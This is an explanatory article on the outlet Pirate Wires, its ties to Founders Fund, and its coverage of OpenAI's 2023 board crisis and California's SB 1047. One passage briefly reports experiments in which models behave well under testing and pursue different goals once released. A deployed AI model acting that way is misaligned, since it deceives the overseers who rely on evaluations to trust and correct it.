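# Pirate Wires and its criticism of AI safety advocates

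## What Pirate Wires is, who pays for it and who reads it

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, started it as a newsletter in 2020 and still edits it. In the debate over AI policy, it has mostly criticized people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe. It published an essay on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023, articles in 2024 on SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, and articles in 2026 on the philanthropic money behind the AI safety field. Much of this criticism concerns the motives of people calling for caution, including who pays them and what they stand to gain. The same questions apply to Pirate Wires, since its founder works for a large investor in AI.

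### The vocabulary of the dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or per hour of work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* also describes it as a social and ideological movement that values empiricism and impartiality. Many effective altruists came to see advanced AI as one of the largest dangers facing humanity, and the movement became a major source of money and staff for work on that danger. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

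AI safety advocates are people and groups who work to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some are effective altruists, but many are not, and they disagree about whether anyone should slow the technology down. Their opponents use "doomer" as a disparaging name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, and "decel", short for decelerationist, for someone who wants AI development slowed. Accelerationists, by contrast, believe that faster technological progress is good and that regulation should not hold it back.

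Pirate Wires uses "decel" loosely. *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023), its essay on the OpenAI board, uses the word alongside "cult members" for people worried about AI. Solana's *We Are the Media Now* (2024), an essay about the news business, applies it to "eat the rich" politics, meaning hostility to business in general. Someone called a "decel" in these articles may never have proposed slowing AI.

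### From newsletter to company

Solana launched a podcast called Problematic in March 2020 and began the newsletter that summer. In the post that opened the Pirate Wires website, he wrote that he had been stuck at home watching San Francisco fall apart while prominent journalists treated what was happening as normal. He disagreed, found that many readers did too, and hired writers and editors. The newsletter grew on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters, before Solana moved it to its own site to give it room to expand.

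Solana divided the coverage among four regular newsletters. The Industry covers the business of technology, the White Pill covers science and engineering optimistically, and Dolores Park covers San Francisco politics. The flagship Pirate Wires letter carries features, guest posts and Solana's own essays. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Pirate Wires*, lists Brandon Gorrell as managing editor and River Page and Sanjana Friedman as writers, but the staff has since changed and grown.

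A subscription costs $20 a month or $120 a year, and the outlet has more than 100,000 subscribers. Some accounts say all of them pay, which seems unlikely because they would bring in more than $12 million a year at the annual price, and Pirate Wires also sends newsletters to people who pay nothing. The launch post presented the paywall as an alternative to writing that chases "cheap advertising revenue". The company also sells advertising, however, and by 2024 Solana was describing the news business as a combination of distribution, paid subscriptions and ads.

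Solana edited non-fiction at Penguin before joining Founders Fund. There he became a vice president for community and brand, according to *Mike Solana*, a short biography from the Foundation for American Innovation. He ran the firm's annual summit, its podcast and Hereticon, a conference for unorthodox thinkers. He stayed at the firm when Pirate Wires became a company. *Silicon Valley's Media War*, an October 2025 podcast episode from Newcomer, introduced him as the firm's chief marketing officer and the editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires.

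Solana's politics began with libertarianism in high school, as he told the magazine Reason in *Mike Solana Wants You*. A brief anarcho-capitalist phase led him to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Founders Fund and became his boss. Christopher Beam's 2024 profile in The Atlantic, *The Most Opinionated Man in America*, records views that don't all fit one party. Solana thinks that building things is good and that the press is too hard on technology companies. He also called the court cases against Donald Trump fake and Trump himself a clown. He rejects the label "techno-optimist", which a Founders Fund colleague, Trae Stephens, has more or less applied to Pirate Wires. Solana says that he values technology and business as such but often criticises particular companies. He has attacked Apple for giving in to activist employees and Google over its Gemini model. He has also called, apparently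 seriously, for geoengineering and genetically modified pet raccoons.

Other journalists describe the outlet's politics in different ways. Politico called it "libertarian-leaning", The Guardian "conservative" and UnHerd "MAGA-adjacent", according to the *Pirate Wires* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. They agree more about its audience. Beam called it required reading for the part of Silicon Valley that dislikes "woke" politics, and Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor, recommended it as a guide to how Trump's supporters in technology think. Solana courts these readers openly. In *We Are the Media Now*, he told rich readers in technology to buy twenty gift subscriptions each, invited the heads of famous companies to arrange subscriptions for their teams, and asked them all to stop giving scoops to reporters who hate them. He called Pirate Wires "value-aligned" with them. These readers are customers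 and potential sources, and some are also subjects of its stories.

### The money, and what Founders Fund owns

Solana raised money around the start of 2023. His essay mentions the round without naming the investors, but Kris Yotam's wiki lists Founders Fund and Thiel as the newsletter's funders. Beam raised the possibility in The Atlantic that Silicon Valley money has too much influence on the outlet, while Solana maintained that it is fully independent. The Generalist, a business publication that writes about Thiel's influence with some admiration, counts Pirate Wires among the projects through which Founders Fund has extended its cultural reach.

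These accounts can be reconciled. Solana founded the company and edits it, so he may well have all the editorial freedom he claims. But Founders Fund also pays him to look after its reputation, and he would hardly need instructions from the firm to publish things it likes. Readers can usefully check what the firm was invested in when a given article came out.

In January 2023 Founders Fund agreed to buy OpenAI shares from existing holders at a $29 billion valuation, The Information reported. The firm bought no more when OpenAI organised another share sale late that year at an $86 billion valuation, and was largely staying out of generative AI at the time. It changed course in 2025 and joined the OpenAI funding round that Fortune (2025) described in August, in which demand was five times the shares on offer. It also raised a $4.6 billion fund that year and soon spent it on seven startups,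 including OpenAI and Anthropic, with an average investment of $600 million, according to The Information. Miles Kruppa reported in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* that Thiel told his investors scale would decide the AI race.

The largest known investment is in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic named Founders Fund as a co-leader of the $30 billion round that valued it at $380 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) dates the deal to 12 February 2026. Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel's Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, puts the firm's stake at $1.25 billion, bought at a $350 billion valuation, which excludes the $30 billion of new money. By May 2026 Founders Fund had another $6 billion to invest, a quarter of it from its own senior management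 and employees, including Thiel.

When Pirate Wires published its essay on the OpenAI board in November 2023, Solana's employer, Founders Fund, had agreed ten months earlier to buy shares in OpenAI, and the company's near-collapse threatened their value. The 2026 articles are harder to explain by this financial interest. Pirate Wires published *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), about the fortunes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to charity, when Founders Fund had well over a billion dollars in the two companies. An outlet that existed only to protect those investments would probably have left Anthropic's employees alone. The financial interest is clearer on regulation, because a fund that owns shares in both companies has an obvious reason to prefer light rules.

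Pirate Wires discloses some interests. Solana told readers that he was an investor in Substack in the same post in which he praised it, and the outlet once flagged an advertiser that stood to gain from a story. He was less careful in *We Are the Media Now*, which names Thiel and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, as examples of the major figures Pirate Wires interviews. The essay doesn't mention that Solana works for Thiel's firm or that the firm has backed Anduril. His job is public knowledge, and regular readers surely know of it. The OpenAI and Anthropic stakes are less well known, and these examples don't show whether readers of the AI coverage are told about them.

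Thiel's view of AI safety has reversed over the same two decades. In the 2000s he was an early donor to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on how to keep a future superhuman AI from doing harm. In 2015 he backed OpenAI, then a nonprofit with a safety mission. By 2025 he was giving private lectures in San Francisco in which he named Yudkowsky as the sort of person who could be the Antichrist, arguing that the Antichrist would come to power by promising to stop dangerous science.

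### Friendly media, and the fellowships on the other side

Pirate Wires belongs to a wave of outlets that people in technology built after deciding that the established press had become hostile to them. Zoë Bernard described the wave for Business Insider in an article excerpted in Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024). She listed the outlets' common targets, including Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes and California's Democratic politicians. Her other main example was All-In, a podcast owned by its four investor hosts, one of whom, David Sacks, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays founded and host TBPN, a daily live show about the technology business. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz runs its own podcasts and newsletters.

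These three mostly interview investors and founders. Pirate Wires often does too, but it also employs writers who report stories. Solana counts among its scoops the reasons Jack Dorsey left the social network Bluesky and the inner workings of Google's Gemini. Some of the reporting has contradicted what its readers might like to hear. In June 2024, as several well-known venture capitalists were declaring their support for Trump, Pirate Wires found that donations from the profession as a whole had barely moved and, when Reid Hoffman's giving to Democrats was included, leaned further left. The reporting gives the outlet more influence on AI policy than a talk show would have, because a factual claim about a bill or a donor can reach people who have never subscribed.

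AI safety funders also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in established newsrooms and pays their salaries. Host newsrooms have included Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and NBC News, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy is the centre's largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both close to the AI safety movement, have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

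The Examiner, a conservative publication, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects, often covered from angles that safety advocates favour. This may reflect donors' influence, but the review did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, and most editors would be interested in chatbots that encourage self-harm or deepfakes that spread misinformation, whoever funded the reporting. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that fellows and host newsrooms have complete autonomy, and the centre says it does not select fellows for their ideology. When its fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helps fund the centre that pays the reporter.

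Funding could bias coverage under either arrangement. Tarbell fellows answer to editors who do not work for the donors, which gives some protection, but the donors still choose to put more reporters on AI than there would otherwise be. The editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, by contrast, is an executive of the investor.

### Its reporting outside AI

Pirate Wires' record on other subjects is uneven. In October 2024 it accused about forty Wikipedia editors, whom it called the "Gang of 40", of a coordinated campaign to delegitimise Israel and flatter radical Islamist groups. Elon Musk shared the article with his followers as proof that far-left activists control Wikipedia, a much broader claim than one about forty accounts on one subject. The outlet kept writing about Wikipedia. In a February 2025 Atlantic article about Musk and Wikipedia, Lila Shroff reported that Pirate Wires had recently published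 eight stories on the encyclopedia.

In a similar story about Reddit, Pirate Wires alleged that a "terrorist network" of pro-Palestine users was manipulating several forums, including the large r/PublicFreakout. Reddit investigated, and a few weeks later reported that it had found no evidence of manipulation on the scale alleged, as Nitish Pahwa wrote in Slate in March 2025. Reddit had reasons to prefer that answer, since it was judging its own platform, and its report doesn't rule out manipulation on a smaller scale. But the company has account data that outsiders lack, and its finding is evidence against a network as large as the one Pirate Wires described.

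The outlet's worst lapse was minor. In June 2024 its Twitter account announced a new Trump cryptocurrency. A token with Trump's initials rose sharply in price on rumours that it was official. Users attached a note calling the post fake news, and some readers wondered if the account had been hacked. The note later came down, but no evidence had turned up that the announcement was true.

Its story about Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events, was much better supported. In December 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Kalshi employees had secretly been paying social media personalities to accuse Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, of crimes. The same month, Marina Temkin reported in TechCrunch that Kalshi's chief executive had admitted, in a since-deleted podcast segment, to enlisting influencers against Polymarket. Pirate Wires had an interest in the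 matter because Polymarket was one of its advertisers, which its article disclosed.

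## November 2023: the essay on OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company. Over the next few days the board appointed two interim chief executives in succession, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had voted him out, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo stayed.

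Solana published *OpenAI, the Complete Story* within days. He argued that a handful of "decel cult members" had captured the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and tried to cripple the company to save the world from an AI demon they had imagined. He was working from press reports and public statements, and he admitted that only the people responsible knew for sure why they had done it, though several of them have since explained their reasons under oath.

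### A board without a stake in the company

Solana starts from OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business that made ChatGPT. He wrote that none of the nonprofit's directors owned equity in the business. Directors of an ordinary company, however ruthless, usually lose money if they wreck it, and he thought OpenAI's directors had no such reason to be careful.

He was right about the structure but only partly right about the equity. The three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, held none, but Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he still had a stake when he left the company in 2024, and said he had not worried about losing it during the weekend after the firing. The director who assembled the case against Altman therefore had a lot of money at risk, which weakens a theory that starts from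 the board having none.

OpenAI's founders also meant the board to be independent of the company's profits. Its duty was to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. The essay's most damaging charge, taken from the New York Times, is that Toner told an executive that destroying the company would fulfil her mission as a director. Sutskever confirmed most of this. He said executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner answered, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her. Her remark is milder than Solana's version and follows from the duty the founders had written down, but employees had every reason to find it alarming.

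### The links to effective altruism and Anthropic

Toner and McCauley sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. McCauley was also on the UK board of Effective Ventures, which Solana identified as her tie to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Solana described both women as "wed to" Open Philanthropy and pointed out that its funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

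The affiliations are documented, but the conflict of interest Solana inferred from them is weak. It links a director to a former employer, that employer to its funder, and the funder to one of its investments. Solana did not identify any job at Open Philanthropy, or payment from it, in McCauley's case. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI. D'Angelo had a more direct conflict, which Solana also noted, because he had founded a product that competed with OpenAI's. Solana did not mention that his own employer, Founders Fund, was an investor in OpenAI. In 2024, Pirate Wires made a similar charge of hidden commercial interest against Dan Hendrycks.

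Altman and Toner did quarrel over Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic's caution and criticised OpenAI, and Altman tried to remove her from the board. Sutskever testified that he found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director and that he had at one point supported her removal.

Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which Solana could not have known. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. This is the best evidence for the essay's suspicions. But the talks ended almost at once, Sutskever didn't know which side had started them, and they came after the firing, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company. If the aim all along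 was to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, it is hard to see why Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did so much of the work on the firing.

### Status, and the charge of a cult

Solana inferred the directors' motives from their affiliations by arguing that status dictates everything in a small, insular group with no money at stake. He reasoned that the directors had no economic motive, so they must have wanted status, and that only other effective altruists could give them the kind they wanted. He concluded that the movement was "a kind of doomsday cult", with blog posts for scripture, an evil AI for a god and Eliezer Yudkowsky for a pope.

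People with no financial interest can also act from conviction, from a sense of duty, or because they are tired of being lied to. Solana partly conceded this when he wrote that the directors, taken at their word, really did think they were saving the world. He gave no example of a director seeking the approval of other effective altruists. The directors' behaviour afterwards doesn't fit the theory well either. If they had fired Altman to impress their friends, they would presumably have told everyone why, but they said almost nothing and left Altman's supporters to explain the firing. Toner gave her first long interview about it six months later.

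The evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is weaker still. He had commented online about the dismissal, and Solana wondered whether this was narcissism or a sign that he had influence over the board. When Yudkowsky later denied having any influence, Solana found the denial suspicious. It is hard to see what Yudkowsky could have posted that Solana would have counted in his favour. According to testimony that has since come out, the people who exchanged memos and screenshots before the firing were Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati and the three independent directors.

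The comparison with a cult mixes a claim about how AI safety advocates live with a claim about whether they are right. The first claim is partly accurate. Holden Karnofsky, long a leader of Open Philanthropy, once sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. People this closely connected can easily mistake agreement among friends for evidence, so outsiders can reasonably discount some of their confidence.

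But that doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. A warning can be true whatever the people giving it are like, and many of the people giving this one are not in the supposed cult. Altman, for example, wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. Parts of the worry can also be tested, which is not usually true of religious beliefs. Researchers had warned that a model might behave well during testing and then pursue different goals once released, and experimenters have since produced this kind of behaviour under certain conditions. These results fall far short of showing that extinction is likely, but they do make it a question for evidence rather than for an essay about the psychology of believers.

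Others besides Solana blamed effective altruism. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Chris Lehane, a crisis adviser in Altman's camp, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, suggested to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that something similar had happened. This explanation suited Altman, though Solana may have reached it independently.

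### What the directors and executives said later

A message quoted in the essay undercuts Solana's explanation that fear of AI led to the firing. In it, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication and said it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Solana used the message to mock the board for firing Altman because he was "a bad texter", but didn't mention that it conflicted with his own account.

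OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that the board's original statement had accurately given its reasons. The firm also found that the board had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

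Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board after close conversations with Altman. Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and never wrote a full report. A company selling AI products would also welcome a finding that safety had nothing to do with Altman's firing. These pressures all favoured Altman, so the review's conclusion that the directors had honestly lost trust in him is more credible than the parts that clear him.

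In May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. These two examples are omissions rather than lies, and she had an obvious interest in defending her decision.

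The testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI matters more, because much of it came from people outside effective altruism. Sutskever approached the others, though Solana had wondered whether they had deceived him with effective altruist arguments. In her video testimony, Toner named his confiding in her as a starting point for the decision (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time" (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). He explained in his deposition that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman, which he had after three directors left in 2023.

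Sutskever's 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The essay casts Murati as loyal to Altman and D'Angelo as arguably the one sane director. Yet most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for them. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

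Sutskever took much of the memo from Murati without checking with the other people involved. For example, she said Altman had wrongly told her that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need approval from the company's safety board. Sutskever never spoke to the lawyer Altman had supposedly cited, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the approval process. He later said that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that OpenAI's board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Farrow and Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they found no single decisive piece of evidence in the documents, only many small episodes that added up.

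Distrust of Altman explains the dismissal much better than belief in AI doom does. It accounts for Murati's and D'Angelo's roles, Sutskever's long wait and the wording of the board's statement. Safety still mattered, and WilmerHale's summary separates it too neatly from distrust. Some of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. In December 2022, for example, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the most controversial ones hadn't been approved. Sutskever told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". Directors who saw OpenAI as an ordinary software company might have settled for a reprimand.

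### Microsoft, and two forecasts

Near the end, Solana criticized his own side. He wrote that almost everyone in Silicon Valley, himself included, had immediately sided with Altman, and that startup enthusiasts were cheering for Microsoft to absorb perhaps the most important company in the world for free. Hardly anyone, he said, had asked who designed OpenAI's strange structure, or what Microsoft's control of the technology would mean for censorship and competition. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he asked. He still thought Microsoft would probably have been a better owner than the "Rationalists", but he could not see why people were cheering.

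It is the best part of the essay, though he missed a more ordinary answer. Many employees stood to make a lot of money from the share sale planned for late 2023, and Thrive, the investor behind it, signalled that the sale would go ahead only if Altman returned. Others were afraid of Microsoft. One former employee, named Campbell in reports of the trial, told the jury that she supported Altman's return because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

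Solana also predicted that if Altman was everything he said he was, OpenAI's censorship would fade and "off will come the AI safety wheels". The second prediction has proved partly right. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, in 2024, and by April 2026 it had closed most of its safety teams, Tech Brew reported. But OpenAI did not abandon safety work altogether. A month after the essay, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. The decline also did not begin with the old board's defeat. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in mid-2023, but four people who worked on or with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between one and two per cent. OpenAI disputes this.

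Solana also predicted that Altman would never lose control again. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and the most serious challenge since then came from Musk, who asked the court to remove Altman. A jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

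## 2024: the coverage of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

In 2024 Pirate Wires turned from OpenAI's board to SB 1047, a California bill titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February, and the state Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Pirate Wires published at least five articles about the bill that summer, criticizing its requirements and, increasingly, the people who had helped Wiener write it.

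The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. No existing model was that large. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis for a hearing on 18 June, before training such a model developers would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure they could shut it down. Before release, they would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable damage by a model that committed a serious crime on its own. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028,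 hire outside auditors. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would supervise them, and the Attorney General could sue.

### "Bugman vs. The Robots" and the cheat sheet

Solana's *Bugman vs. The Robots*, which Pirate Wires ran on 31 May, opened by claiming that the bill would "effectively ban open-source AI development in the state". Anyone can download and modify an open-source model. The bill contained no such ban, and every open model then available fell below its threshold. But the worry had a basis, because the bill included a shutdown duty and a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) finds that early versions clearly limited this duty to models the developer controlled. An amendment in June made that limit ambiguous, and another in August resolved the ambiguity in favour of open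 source.

In his next paragraph, Solana asked whether anyone wanted AI open-sourced for a hostile government to clone if engineers were really building a "synthetic God" more decisive in war than nuclear weapons. He also asked why venture capitalists on social media treated such questions as unacceptable. These questions complicated his own complaint, since they were close to the case Wiener's supporters were making. He still called Wiener a "bugman" and wondered who might be "pulling the strings from the shadows", a question Pirate Wires spent much of the summer on.

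On 17 July, Sanjana Friedman went through the bill's terms in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, the most informative of the articles. She got the thresholds right and quoted many provisions exactly. She also noted that the computing power behind the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so several models would probably cross the threshold within about a year.

Her criticisms were less reliable. She wrote that AI researchers would have to swear that their models posed no "unreasonable risk", although nobody agreed on what harm such models could do. The bill actually required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to sign a statement certifying that the company had complied with it. Compliance did involve a judgement about risk, so her objection has some merit. But perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, as Brookings points out,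 so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified.

Friedman also wrote that the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds "as it sees fit". Under the bill, the division could not change the $100 million minimum, and it had to base any other change on scientific evidence and accepted standards. She thought developers would have to report any model that acted without a user's request, even if the action was harmless, but the bill limited reports to incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

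She expected few further changes to the bill, but on 15 August Wiener made many. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model had no duties under the bill. These changes removed several of Friedman's main objections, but a board of appointees, the audits and the duty to prevent unreasonable risks remained.

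### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

One of the bill's three co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly on 16 July. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Three days later, in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) suggested that Hendrycks could profit from the law he was promoting. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, which can't be right because it mentions testimony Hendrycks gave on 2 July. The copy on the Pirate Wires website has the correct date, 19 July.

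Gorrell's account begins with Wiener contacting CAIS about AI regulation, after which CAIS set up a lobbying group, the CAIS Action Fund. This is well supported. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that CAIS created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch, and a charity could not do that kind of policy work itself. Calvin later gave Pirate Wires more detail, and an editor's note added that Wiener approached the new fund about co-sponsoring the bill. The note is inconsistent, because it also reports Calvin as saying that this approach came before the fund existed. In either order, Wiener went to CAIS, so Hendrycks doesn't seem to have gone looking for a law that would bring him customers.

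Gorrell then claimed that the fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call", a distinction Gorrell thought might be semantic. Hendrycks knew the bill well and defended it in detail soon after Wiener introduced it, but other people wrote parts of it too. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, came up with the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and sympathised with the bill's supporters. The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote several of the main definitions in June.

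The same committee made audits compulsory. Until then, the bill would only have had the state set up a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors. The lack of an audit requirement in the earlier version is evidence against the idea that CAIS designed the bill to create demand for audits. Gorrell's article also wrongly said at first that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors, a statement that another editor's note withdrew. He may have been relying on the June text, under which the division would have accredited them.

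Hendrycks replied publicly before the article appeared, because others had already raised the conflict of interest. He said the bill's audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that such an auditor would still need test results, which a tool like Shade could supply. This is the article's best argument, because the bill obliged developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and Gray Swan sold a product for testing models. Gorrell also noted that Hendrycks had described himself as an adviser, while the company's website listed him as its co-founder and chief strategy adviser.

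Gorrell showed that Hendrycks had a financial interest in a company that might gain from the bill. That was worth reporting, and it would have been a conflict of interest even if it never affected anything Hendrycks did. But Gorrell did not show that the interest shaped the bill, and he identified no clause that Hendrycks had written or changed to suit Gray Swan. Only a handful of developers could afford a $100 million training run, so the law would have created few customers for the company. Hendrycks had also expressed concern about AI publicly before Gray Swan launched. In May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

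Gorrell's larger prediction, that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" by setting the standards for safe AI, was speculation, since the bill gave the company no role in setting standards. He also suggested that a British government contract worth about £129,000 put Gray Swan in a good position to sponsor a similar law there, but such a small contract is weak evidence for that. He did not mention that Hendrycks advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although xAI was a likely target of the bill.

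### The divestment

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on SB 1047. It said that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements and that its business did not depend on the bill.

The announcement came six days after Gorrell's article and is the clearest sign that Pirate Wires had any effect on the fight over SB 1047. The outlet probably deserves some of the credit, though Hendrycks was already answering critics two days before the article appeared. In November, after he had given up the stake, Fortune (2024) was still recounting the charge, along with his promise to divest.

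After the bill's defeat, Alexander defended Hendrycks as incorruptible, writing that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity after "trolls" invented a conflict of interest. A footnote in Astral Codex Ten then corrected this. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down. Refusing that sum is good evidence that money was not his main motive. But one Astral Codex Ten reader rightly objected that the critics might not have been trolls, since the Gray Swan conflict was real, and Hendrycks had more or less accepted the point by selling his stake.

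### Dean Ball on the bill's supporters

As the Assembly vote approached, Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to CA's AI Bill as it Nears Vote* described academics and politicians joining Silicon Valley against the bill. Opposition had grown since June, when about forty organisations had registered their support and about twenty their opposition. Pluribus News later reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the former House Speaker calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems".

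In a guest essay that month, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the technology policy writer Dean W. Ball tried to explain why Wiener pressed on. Ball thought almost everyone concerned outside effective altruism opposed the bill. In his view, Wiener persisted because effective altruists had long influenced him and because California's legislators saw themselves as regulators for the whole country. The bill did reach well beyond California, since it applied to any developer doing business there.

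Ball was too quick to dismiss the bill's supporters. The June list included many AI safety groups and small start-ups, but also the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a California branch of the progressive group Indivisible. Friedman had picked out a German think tank, a Swedish start-up and some graphic design firms from the same list, and left out the union. Someone could mock the opponents just as easily, since they included the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association. Astral Codex Ten reported that a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Most respondents had probably thought little about the bill, but the result is evidence against the idea that only a sect wanted it.

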